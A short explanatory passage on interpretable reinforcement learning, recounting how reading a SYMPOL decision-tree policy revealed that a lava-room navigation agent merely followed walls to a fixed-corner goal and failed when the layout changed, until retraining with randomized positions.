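Sometimes a flaw can be found just by reading the policy. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree to cross a room with lava in it and reach a goal, and it succeeded every time. The tree's rules only made the agent follow the wall and avoid lava, which worked because the goal was always in the same corner. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as neural policies did. A test with a moved goal would have exposed the problem in either kind of policy, but only if someone had thought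 to run it. After retraining with the goal and lava in random positions, the agent recognized the goal and could reach it in the rearranged rooms.
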